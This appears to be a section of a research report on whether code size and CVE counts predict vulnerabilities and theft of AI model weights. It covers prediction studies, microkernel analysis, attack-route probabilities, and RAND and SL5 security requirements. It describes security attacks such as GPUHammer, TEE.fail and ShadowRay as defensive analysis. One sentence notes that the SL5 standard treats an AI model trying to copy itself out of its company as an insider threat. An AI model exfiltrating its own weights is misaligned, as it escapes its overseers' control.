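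Windows Vista had more than 40 million lines of code but only 66 published vulnerabilities by April 2009. In *Searching for a Needle in a Haystack*, Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams (2010) used a wider range of measurements to predict which Vista binaries (compiled program files) Microsoft had changed in security updates. They measured how much the code had changed, how complex it was, how thoroughly Microsoft had tested it, what it depended on, and how the company had organised the engineers.

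Across 100 random splits, the best median precision was 0.67 and the best median recall was about 0.2, so even the best model by recall typically missed about four in five vulnerable binaries. A separate model based on the names of the files each binary depends on had a median precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.40. The models were more useful for choosing which binary to inspect first, since the top-ranked binary was vulnerable in 63% to 84% of the splits, depending on the measurements used.

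The size of a Vista binary correlated only weakly with its number of vulnerabilities, at 0.281 on a scale from −1 to 1. The highest correlation for any measurement was 0.292, for the number of times engineers had edited the code. But very few binaries had any known vulnerabilities, which makes a high correlation hard to reach even if size matters a lot.

### What the Firefox and Linux results mean for line counts

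Shin, Meneely and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics*, used 28 measurements of files to predict vulnerabilities in Firefox and in the Linux kernel of Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4. They grouped 34 Firefox releases into 11 sets, trained a model on three consecutive sets and tested it on the next. They had only one kernel release, with 258 known vulnerabilities, so they divided its files at random for training and testing.

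Combining measurements of complexity, code changes and developer activity gave recall above 0.80 for both products, but precision was below 0.05. In one set of Firefox releases, the combined model flagged about 2,640 of 11,000 files. Shin and colleagues estimate that checking them at one file a day would take one engineer more than seven years.

| Study and product | Measurements | Precision | Recall |
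|---|---|---|---|
| Neuhaus and colleagues, Mozilla | Function calls | 0.70 | Not stated as an average |
| Neuhaus and colleagues, Mozilla | Imports | Not stated as an average | 0.45 |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, Vista | Code and organisation | At most 0.67 | At most about 0.2 |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, Vista | Names of dependencies | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Shin and colleagues, Firefox and Linux | Complexity, changes and developers | Below 0.05 | Above 0.80 |

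The precision is low mostly because vulnerable files are rare. Suppose a product has 10,000 files, of which 100 are vulnerable, and a model flags 80% of the vulnerable files and 20% of the others. It flags 80 vulnerable files and 1,980 others, so its precision is about 4%. On a test set with 100 files of each kind, the same model would have a precision of 80%. Anyone reading a claim about a vulnerability predictor should therefore check what share of the test files were vulnerable.

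The models that used only complexity measurements, including file length, are the most relevant to counting lines. In Firefox, they flagged files containing 74% to 85% of the code. Reading those files would have taken between 7% less and 3% more effort than reading files chosen at random. The flagged code had roughly as many known vulnerabilities per line as the rest.

This makes size a poor way to find unusually dangerous code, but it fits the premise that vulnerabilities are roughly proportional to the amount of code, at least within one product. The old code in Ozment and Schechter's OpenBSD study showed the same pattern. Removing a large, typical part of a trusted base's code would probably remove a similar share of its flaws.

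Development history predicted vulnerabilities better than complexity did. For the Linux kernel, the number of developers who had changed a file was the only measurement that on its own met Shin and colleagues' targets for recall and false alarms in more than half of the tests. Zimmermann and colleagues cite Meneely and Williams's earlier study of the same kernel, in which files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to have a vulnerability. Outsiders can only collect these data if they have the full version history, which is available for Linux but not for NVIDIA's closed firmware.

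### Predicting with the labels available at the time

A random split can train a model on flaws from 2006 and test it on flaws from 2004, which nobody could do in practice. Shin and colleagues avoided this for Firefox by testing on later releases. However, they counted a file as vulnerable if anyone had fixed a vulnerability in it by the time of their analysis. Their training data for an early release could therefore include flaws found years later.

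*The Importance of Accounting for Real-World Labelling When Predicting Software Vulnerabilities* (Jimenez, Rwemalika and Papadakis, 2019) drew attention to the problem of unreliable labels. A file with an undiscovered flaw is labelled as clean, so a model trained on it learns to classify similar files as safe.

The delay is long in the Linux kernel. According to *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (2026), a study of models that check each code change as developers make it, vulnerabilities took this long to fix:

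| Time to fix | Share of vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Less than a week | 0.25% |
| A week to a month | 2.51% |
| A month to a year | 29.20% |
| One to five years | 40.27% |
| More than five years | 27.77% |

About 68% of the kernel flaws in the table stayed in the code for more than a year. Someone training a model on year-old kernel code would therefore have the correct label for only about a third of the flaws in it. The real share of correctly labeled flaws is probably lower, because the table cannot include flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

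*Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog* (2025) proposes a stricter test. At each point in time, the model may use only the code and labels that existed then, and researchers check its predictions against labels from the following period. Splitting the files by date is not enough if the older files carry today's labels.

Newer models take the code itself as input instead of measurements of it. *From Lab to Reality* (2025) describes tests of deep-learning models and large language models on code newer than their training data. Each model classifies one function at a time as vulnerable or not. One test pairs each vulnerable function with its fixed version, which is useful because a model that flags both may be detecting a risky kind of code without detecting the flaw.

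A model that can do this is searching for vulnerabilities more than predicting them. Cheap searches also make rankings less valuable, since an operator who can afford to scan every file doesn't need to know which to scan first. Rankings would still help the operator decide where people should check the results, or where to spend money on slower, more careful analysis.

### Comparing products and forecasting totals

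A model that ranks Firefox files well may be useless for choosing between Firefox and another browser. Within one product, the same organisation usually decides what to publish, and many of the same people search for flaws. Neither is true across products. The figures in the studies show how misleading a simple comparison can be:

| Product | Vulnerabilities | Lines of code | Vulnerabilities per thousand lines |
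|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Vista | 66 | Over 40 million | 0.0017 |
| Red Hat's Linux kernel | 258 | Over 3 million | 0.086 |
| Firefox, counting advisories | 197 | Over 2 million | 0.10 |
| Firefox, counting bug reports | 560 | Over 2 million | 0.28 |

Red Hat's kernel appears to have about 50 times the vulnerability density of Windows Vista. Part of the gap could be real, but the counts cover different periods, and the companies had different rules for reporting flaws. Firefox's density almost triples if we count bug reports instead of advisories. A buyer comparing AMD's driver with NVIDIA's would have the same problem.

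Forecasting a total is different again, since it doesn't require knowing which files contain the flaws. *Method to Better Predict Software Vulnerabilities* (2006) reports on two approaches by Yashwant Malaiya's group at Colorado State University. One estimates the number of vulnerabilities per thousand lines. The other fits past discoveries to a logistic curve, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, and finally levels off. A general form is

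N(t) = B / (1 + a × e^(−kt))

where N(t) is the number of vulnerabilities found by time t, B is the eventual total, k is the speed of discovery, and a sets the starting point. Malaiya hoped that such forecasts would help developers prepare for the number of patches they would need.

Early in the curve, very different values of B can fit the data almost equally well. New search tools change k, and new code adds to B, so a curve fitted to NVIDIA's CVEs up to May 2026 would have had little chance of predicting September's count. The simplest forecast, that the next bulletin would list as many CVEs as the last, would have been wrong by a factor of 7.5.

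The same simple forecast would have worked well for Linux, whose weekly CVE count barely changed between 2025 and late July 2026, though some of that agreement may be luck. Past totals are a reasonable way to plan a patching team's workload when the reporting rules stay the same, but they are a poor way to estimate how many flaws remain.

### Linux vulnerabilities under a microkernel

Biggs and colleagues took all 115 Linux CVEs rated critical as of late 2017 and asked what would happen to these flaws in a hypothetical operating system with the same features, built on seL4. seL4 leaves drivers, file systems and network software outside the kernel.

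They then imagined a bug-free application that needs a network connection, stored files and a display. For each CVE, they asked whether an attacker could still harm this application, and assumed the worst effect that the description allowed. Two of them judged each flaw independently, and the third decided when they disagreed. They left out three CVEs with too little information, which left 112:

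| Judgement | CVEs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A microkernel would eliminate the threat | 33 | 29% |
| A formally verified microkernel would eliminate it | 12 | 11% |
| The attacker could only stop a service | 19 | 17% |
| The attacker could still read or alter some data | 43 | 38% |
| The change would make no difference | 5 | 4% |

Biggs and colleagues conclude that 96% of the flaws would no longer be critical. For model weights, the number that could still reveal secrets is more useful. In their detailed list, they mark a loss of confidentiality for 16 of the 43 flaws in the fourth row. Adding the five in the last row gives 21, or 19% of the total.

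That figure is probably too low for an inference node. The imagined application uses a display but keeps no secrets on a GPU, so a graphics driver flaw might count as a threat to what appears on the screen but not to the application's secrets. On the example node, however, the GPU driver can reach the weights. The other 27 flaws in the fourth row threaten integrity and availability but not confidentiality. If all of them were in GPU drivers, the number that could reveal weights would rise from 21 to 48, or 43%.

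The judgements also depend on assumptions about how well the application is designed. Biggs and colleagues discuss a file-system flaw, CVE-2015-8961, that could reveal every stored file. They write that it could do no more than stop the service, because a careful application would encrypt its files, but their list also marks it as a threat to confidentiality and integrity. This one flaw barely changes the totals. The paper does not report how often the two judges disagreed.

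The judges also had a stake in the answer. Heiser writes in *microkernels really do improve security* (2018), a post on his blog microkerneldude, that he has spent about 25 years improving microkernels and that he did the analysis with two undergraduates. This doesn't make the results wrong, and others can repeat the analysis because the list is public, but a panel that included Linux developers would be more convincing.

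A bigger limit, which no panel could remove, is that Biggs and colleagues could examine only the flaws people had found in Linux. The imagined system would need millions of lines of new or rewritten code with flaws of its own, and their method counts none of those flaws. Their estimate of about nine percentage points of statistical uncertainty doesn't cover them either.

The study also mainly tests the effect of restricting privileges, not of reducing code size. The microkernel design would still need a file system and drivers, but a bug in one of them would give an attacker less access. This supports separating components that don't need the weights from those that do. It is much weaker evidence about whether halving the code in a GPU driver would halve its vulnerabilities.

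### The untested case of accelerators

None of these studies tested a data-centre accelerator driver separately, and none covered GPU firmware. Their results come mostly from browsers and general-purpose operating systems, so applying them to the example node requires some guesswork. A GPU driver has an unusual amount of hardware-specific code, and a single company often writes most of it, so the number of developers who have changed a file may mean something different there than in the Linux kernel.

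AMD's amdgpu driver would be the easiest place to start because its version history is public and the kernel team's CVE records name the affected files. Researchers could take the driver as it was at the start of 2025 and rank its files by length, by past vulnerabilities and by number of developers, using only what was known then. They could then check which ranking best predicted the flaws found over the next year, and do a separate check for flaws that could expose memory. They should test the generated headers separately.

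The premises would be harder to test on NVIDIA's open kernel modules, because NVIDIA's CVE descriptions often name only a driver layer or feature. Researchers would have to compare releases to work out which files each fix changed. Only NVIDIA has the data to test any of the premises on the firmware.

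## Whether these measures predict theft of weights

The public knows of too few thefts of model weights to check whether weights are stolen more often from servers with more trusted code or more CVEs. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identifies at least one leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing news reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Both models leaked after the companies had given copies to outsiders, and a leak of that kind doesn't require a flaw in a driver or a kernel.

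It is still possible to work out what a theft requires, and then to see which of those requirements the counts describe.

### From a flaw to a stolen copy

A flaw in the GPU driver leads to the theft of weights only if all of these are true:

- The attacker can reach the flawed code.
- The attacker knows of the flaw and can exploit it before the operator installs a fix.
- Exploiting it gives access to the weights, or to a key that decrypts them.
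- The attacker can move a very large file out of the data centre before anyone stops it.

The chance of a theft through the driver is therefore the product of four chances, each of which assumes that the earlier conditions hold:

p = r × v × a × e

Here r is the chance of reaching the code, v the chance of having a usable flaw, a the chance of getting access to the weights, and e the chance of getting them out. With invented yearly values of 50%, 20%, 50% and 20%, p is 1%.

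Line counts and CVE counts are evidence about v. Measures of reachable code help estimate r, and a CVE's described effects are rough evidence about a. None of these measures is evidence about e.

Even v does not rise and fall in step with the number of flaws, because an attacker needs only one. If the driver has n usable flaws and the attacker has the same independent chance q of knowing each, then

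v = 1 − (1 − q)^n

The table compares two attackers, again with invented numbers. The weaker one has a 0.2% chance of knowing any given flaw, and the stronger one has a 5% chance.

| Usable flaws in the driver | Weaker attacker has at least one | Stronger attacker has at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18% | 99% |
| 50 | 10% | 92% |
| 5 | 1% | 23% |

Reducing the number of flaws from 100 to 50 almost halves the weaker attacker's chance of success, but lowers the stronger attacker's by only about seven percentage points. If the number of flaws is roughly proportional to the amount of code, cutting a driver in half would protect fairly well against ordinary criminals but poorly against a state, while cutting it by 95% would help against both.

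Weights differ from most secrets in the last condition, getting the file out. RAND notes that leading models take up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. Sending out the 400 gigabytes of weights on the example node would take about 53 minutes at one gigabit per second, and 37 days at one megabit per second. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder case, the techniques and know-how behind AI systems, some of which a person can pass on in a brief conversation. A cap on outgoing data would be useless there, but for weights it could easily matter more than the size of the driver.

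### Several routes to the same weights

An attacker who can't get in through the driver can try something else. RAND lists 38 "attack vectors" for stealing weights, in nine categories, and points out that different kinds can often act as independent paths. If p_i is the yearly chance of a theft by route i, and the routes really are independent, the chance of at least one theft is

P = 1 − ∏(1 − p_i)

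The symbol ∏ means that the terms for all the routes are multiplied together. Suppose the yearly chance is 1% through the driver, 3% through the serving program and 5% through stolen credentials. The chance that all three fail is 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 0.912, so the chance of a theft is 8.8%. These are the effects of some possible improvements:

| Improvement | Yearly chance of theft |
|---|---|
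| None | 8.8% |
| Halve the chance through the driver | 8.3% |
| Close the driver route completely | 7.9% |
| Halve the chance through the serving program | 7.4% |
| Halve the chance through stolen credentials | 6.4% |
| Halve all three, for instance by limiting outgoing data | 4.4% |

A perfect driver would leave about nine-tenths of the risk in place.

But the conclusion depends on the invented numbers. If the driver route had a 20% chance instead of 1%, the total would be 26%, and halving that chance would lower the total to 17%. The real values are not public, and probably no one has good estimates of them.

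Putting RAND's scores for attackers' capabilities into the formula would greatly overstate the risk for some routes. RAND scores each attack vector from 1 to 5 for five classes of attacker. The scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and they assume that the victim is an average technology company with basic security. RAND also counts an attack as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even when the theft still needs further steps.

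The list is more useful for showing how much the counts leave out. About eight of the 38 vectors exploit software flaws, counting flaws in access controls and machine-learning libraries. The rest include bribery, break-ins, wiretaps, stolen passwords and forgotten copies of the weights. The vectors are not equally likely, so this doesn't mean that software accounts for a fifth of the risk. But RAND says extra investment in defending against one category does not make up for a gap in another.

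### When routes share a cause

Real attack routes are seldom independent. RAND describes how the breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's own computer. The software's maker had released a fix more than two years earlier. The attackers used the flaw to record the employee's password, which gave them access to sensitive company material. Anyone who assigned separate probabilities to software flaws and stolen credentials would have treated this single attack as two.

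The case also shows a gap in the example node's inventory. If an administrator can release the decryption key from a laptop, that laptop passes the inclusion test, but someone counting trusted code would be unlikely to include its media player.

The attacker is another shared cause. Suppose that a state targets the company in one year out of ten. In that year, it has a 10% chance of stealing the weights through the driver, 30% through the serving program and 50% through credentials. In other years there is no risk. The long-run averages are still 1%, 3% and 5%, but the total falls from 8.8% to 6.9% because successes by different routes tend to fall in the same years. Halving the chance through the driver now lowers the total by less than 0.2 percentage points, compared with nearly 0.5 when the routes were independent. In the year of the attack, it lowers the chance of a theft from 69% to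 67%.

Shared causes of failure matter much more when an attacker has to get through every layer of defence. Suppose a server has four layers and an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past each. If the layers are independent, the chance of getting past all four is 0.01%. But if the attacker could switch off every layer with one stolen administrator account, and has a 1% chance of stealing it, the overall chance is about 1%, roughly a hundred times higher.

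RAND makes a similar point about zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. Monitoring software and a few layers of defence can stop an attacker who has two zero-days, but may fail against one who has 50.

### Flaws that attackers have used

Most published vulnerabilities are not known to have been used in an attack. RAND found almost 30,000 with a severity score of 9 or more in the decade to July 2023. For 2022, it used AttackerKB, a database to which security researchers contribute, to identify at least 186 exploited vulnerabilities, 47 of which had a high or very high value to attackers. The CVE list grew by roughly 25,000 entries that year, so the known exploited share was under 1%.

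Two public resources help separate the exploited flaws from the rest. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) maintains the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, which includes a flaw only if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that attackers have exploited it, and users have a clear way to deal with it. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), run by an international association of security teams called FIRST, estimates the chance that somebody will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days.

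By 2025, the GPU entries in KEV included flaws in Arm's Mali and Qualcomm's Adreno drivers, which are mostly for phones. The catalogue also listed a flaw in Docker's desktop container software and one in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. The example node runs none of these products, but it runs Linux, and KEV includes CVE-2013-2094, the kernel flaw that attackers exploited through `perf_event_open`. CISA added it in 2022, nine years after it became public.

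An operator can compare the catalogue with the node's own CVE tally in a few minutes, and any match deserves an urgent fix. EPSS scores need more care because they estimate the chance of exploitation anywhere in the world, not on one particular server. If each of the 12 Linux driver flaws from May 2026 had a score of 0.1% (an invented figure), the chance that someone somewhere would exploit at least one of them within 30 days would be about 1.2%. That calculation assumes that the exploitation of each flaw is independent of the others, which is doubtful for a dozen flaws in the same driver.

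Finding no match in KEV and only low EPSS scores is reassuring about common criminals. It is weak evidence about states, for several reasons:

- **A zero-day usually has no CVE.** Without one, it can't appear in KEV or get an EPSS score.
- **Somebody has to notice the attack.** Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.
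- **States can use a flaw sparingly.** EPSS learns from exploitation that defenders have detected, so it is better suited to attacks on thousands of machines than to a single attack on one AI company.

RAND cites its own 2017 study, in which the median delay between an exploit developer finding a zero-day and an outsider finding the same flaw was five years. It also cites Google's Project Zero, which has recorded an average of about 30 zero-days a year that attackers were already using when defenders discovered them. That count is a minimum, since some go undetected.

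OpenSSL, for example, encrypts the weights on their way to the GPUs in the confidential configuration. According to RAND, OpenSSL had 21 reported high-severity flaws over about nine years. RAND concludes from cases like this that capable attackers probably know of several unreported flaws at any given time. An up-to-date copy of OpenSSL with no entries in KEV could still contain one of them.

RAND cites a 2024 report by the security company Oligo on ShadowRay, which Oligo called the first known attack campaign against AI workloads. The attackers targeted Ray, a framework that spreads AI work across several machines and that vLLM can use. Ray's makers disputed that the behaviour the attackers exploited was a vulnerability, because they had designed Ray to run inside a protected network. Some scanning tools did not report the flaw because of this dispute, and a count that excluded disputed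 CVEs would also have left it out, even though attackers were using it.

### Risks that have no line count

Some threats to an inference node don't depend on bugs in its software, including its driver. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto published *GPUHammer*, which showed that a program can flip bits in GPU memory that it has no permission to change by accessing the memory in certain patterns. They demonstrated this on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card, and ruined the accuracy of image-recognition models by altering the models' weights.

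GPUHammer changed weights but did not read them, so it is a weaker threat to secrecy than to integrity. It also reported no flipped bits on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory. The B200's memory is closer to the A100's. NVIDIA recommends error correction as a defence against such attacks, and it repairs single flipped bits. But memory also holds the tables that keep one program's data apart from another's, so a flipped bit could in principle weaken that separation.

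TEE.fail, also from 2025, is more directly relevant to the confidential configuration. Researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix recorded traffic between a server's processor and its DDR5 memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. From this traffic they recovered secret keys that sign attestation documents on Intel processors and, on AMD processors, other keys held inside the confidential VM. With an Intel signing key, an attacker could make an unprotected machine look like a genuine confidential VM, and a key management service that trusted the signature would send that machine the key that decrypts the weights.

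The attack requires physical access to a server, and Intel and AMD do not promise protection against such attacks. NVIDIA's position is less clear because its documents are inconsistent about basic physical attacks. Removing code from the guest would not have helped against this attack.

The risk from people with legitimate access is even harder to measure. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. RAND adds that an employee may help an attacker unknowingly, because a foreign agency can pretend to be anyone and make its request look harmless. Such help doesn't depend on technical flaws. The closest equivalent to a line count is the number of people with authorised access to the weights. Some of the experts insisted on reducing that number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary, impractical or unjustified.

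Software can also misuse legitimate access. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) warns of "composition attacks", in which an attacker combines individually permitted operations to leak data. Every program involved could be correct, signed and free of CVEs. The standard also treats an AI model that tries to copy itself out of the company as a kind of insider.

### What RAND and the SL5 standard require of trusted code

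If size or CVE counts were good predictors of theft, we might expect the most demanding security guidance to set limits on them. RAND's overview of its five security levels contains no maximum number of lines and no maximum number of CVEs. It does say a good deal about trusted code at the top three levels:

| Level | Intended to stop | Requirements for code | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
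| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Code that accesses the weights has as little attack surface and outside code as possible | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state attackers | The remaining attack surface is small enough for people to review thoroughly, often by hand | 4 |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Software comes from the organisation itself or an extremely reliable supplier | 8 |

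RAND describes reducing the attack surface as the key theme of SL3. It quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who said that if an attacker is persistent, "the attack surface is the vulnerability", and finding a bug is a detail. On that view, the number of bugs found so far matters much less than how much code the attacker can try to exploit.

The requirement for SL4 implies a size limit that depends on the reviewers, since a large team with good tools can review more code than a small one. This limit is essentially Anderson's 1972 condition on the size of a reference monitor. An ordinary node with a full Linux kernel and NVIDIA's driver is far from meeting it.

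The only numbers in RAND's overview that resemble a threshold for the system's design are the numbers of layers in the last column. Extra layers usually mean extra code, so a strict limit on lines of code could discourage a company from adding them.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from leading AI companies, wrote the SL5 standard. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group's page introducing the project, says that current best practices at those companies do not reach SL5. The standard assumes attackers comparable to 1,000 experts who work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

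Thiergart and colleagues place every system with direct access to the weights inside a "Weight Enclave", a part of a network with no connection to the outside world. The enclave may contain "only minimal necessary software", but they set no limit on lines of code, so the amount is left to judgement. The organisation must test, approve and sign all code before it runs, and nobody may write and run code interactively inside the enclave. The March 2026 version is a preliminary draft that mainly covers measures with long lead times, such as buildings and chips, so a later version could add a line limit.

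One of its hardware requirements would shrink the trusted base more than any plausible limit on lines of code. The accelerator must be able to block the host from its memory, and data must stay encrypted until it is inside the accelerator. If this protection worked for model weights, the server's kernel, the GPU's kernel-mode driver and most of the serving program would never handle them in plaintext. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024 that removes the CPU from the trusted base in this way. But they note that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs still rely on the CPU's protected environment for memory isolation and code verification, so the example node could not meet the requirement. The accelerator's firmware would still have to be trusted, and outsiders can't count its lines.

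The standard also requires a hardware limit on the rate at which data can leave an enclave, set so that copying out the weights would take impractically long. The limit addresses the fourth condition for a theft, whichever flaw or password the attacker used to get in. It depends on the weights being much larger than the legitimate output, which may not hold for a small model with many users. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet settled on specific rates.

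Another of their rules shows why a limit on code could backfire. Traffic between two sites must pass through at least two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers. The second device adds firmware, and probably CVEs, but it reduces the amount of code that must be trusted on its own. An attacker who breaks one device must still break the other, so under the inclusion test neither device alone exposes the traffic.

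### Why the counts are still worth keeping

The best argument for measuring size is that a team cannot meet RAND's requirement for SL4 without it, because whether they can review all the security-critical code depends on how much there is. Suppose a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour. NVIDIA's 1.17 million lines of kernel modules would take one person 5,850 hours, or more than three years, and NVIDIA would have replaced that version several times by then. The 18,000-line security monitor in Argos would take 90 hours. The reading speed is invented, but NVIDIA's modules would take far longer to review than the monitor at any realistic speed.

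In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo also writes that leading AI companies can have up to billions of lines of code, which makes their software difficult to secure. He wants the US government to fund better tools for auditing software and proving it correct. His source for the billions figure is an article about Google's entire code repository, most of which presumably never handles a model's weights. Counting only the trusted code would show how much of that code is relevant to theft.

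Size also gives some information about flaws that no CVE list can include, because deleting code removes any flaws in it, even a zero-day that a state has kept secret for years. Few other measures available to an outsider give any information about unknown flaws.

CVE tallies are useful because many attackers rely on publicly known flaws. RAND gives the example of SamSam, ransomware that attackers used between 2015 and 2018 to exploit flaws identified in 2010 to 2012. It had reportedly earned its creators $5.9 million by 2018. An operator who keeps a tally for each component knows which fixes are missing, whether or not the total predicts anything.

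The other routes to the weights matter less when choosing between two designs for the same server. Both designs would usually have the same administrators, building and key management service, so the chance of theft through those routes would be the same for both. In the route model, the design with the lower chance of theft through its software has the lower total, however large the other risks are. Line counts and CVE counts can help with that choice if the same counting rules apply to both designs. They cannot show whether the reduction in risk is worth paying for, since that depends on the size of the other risks.
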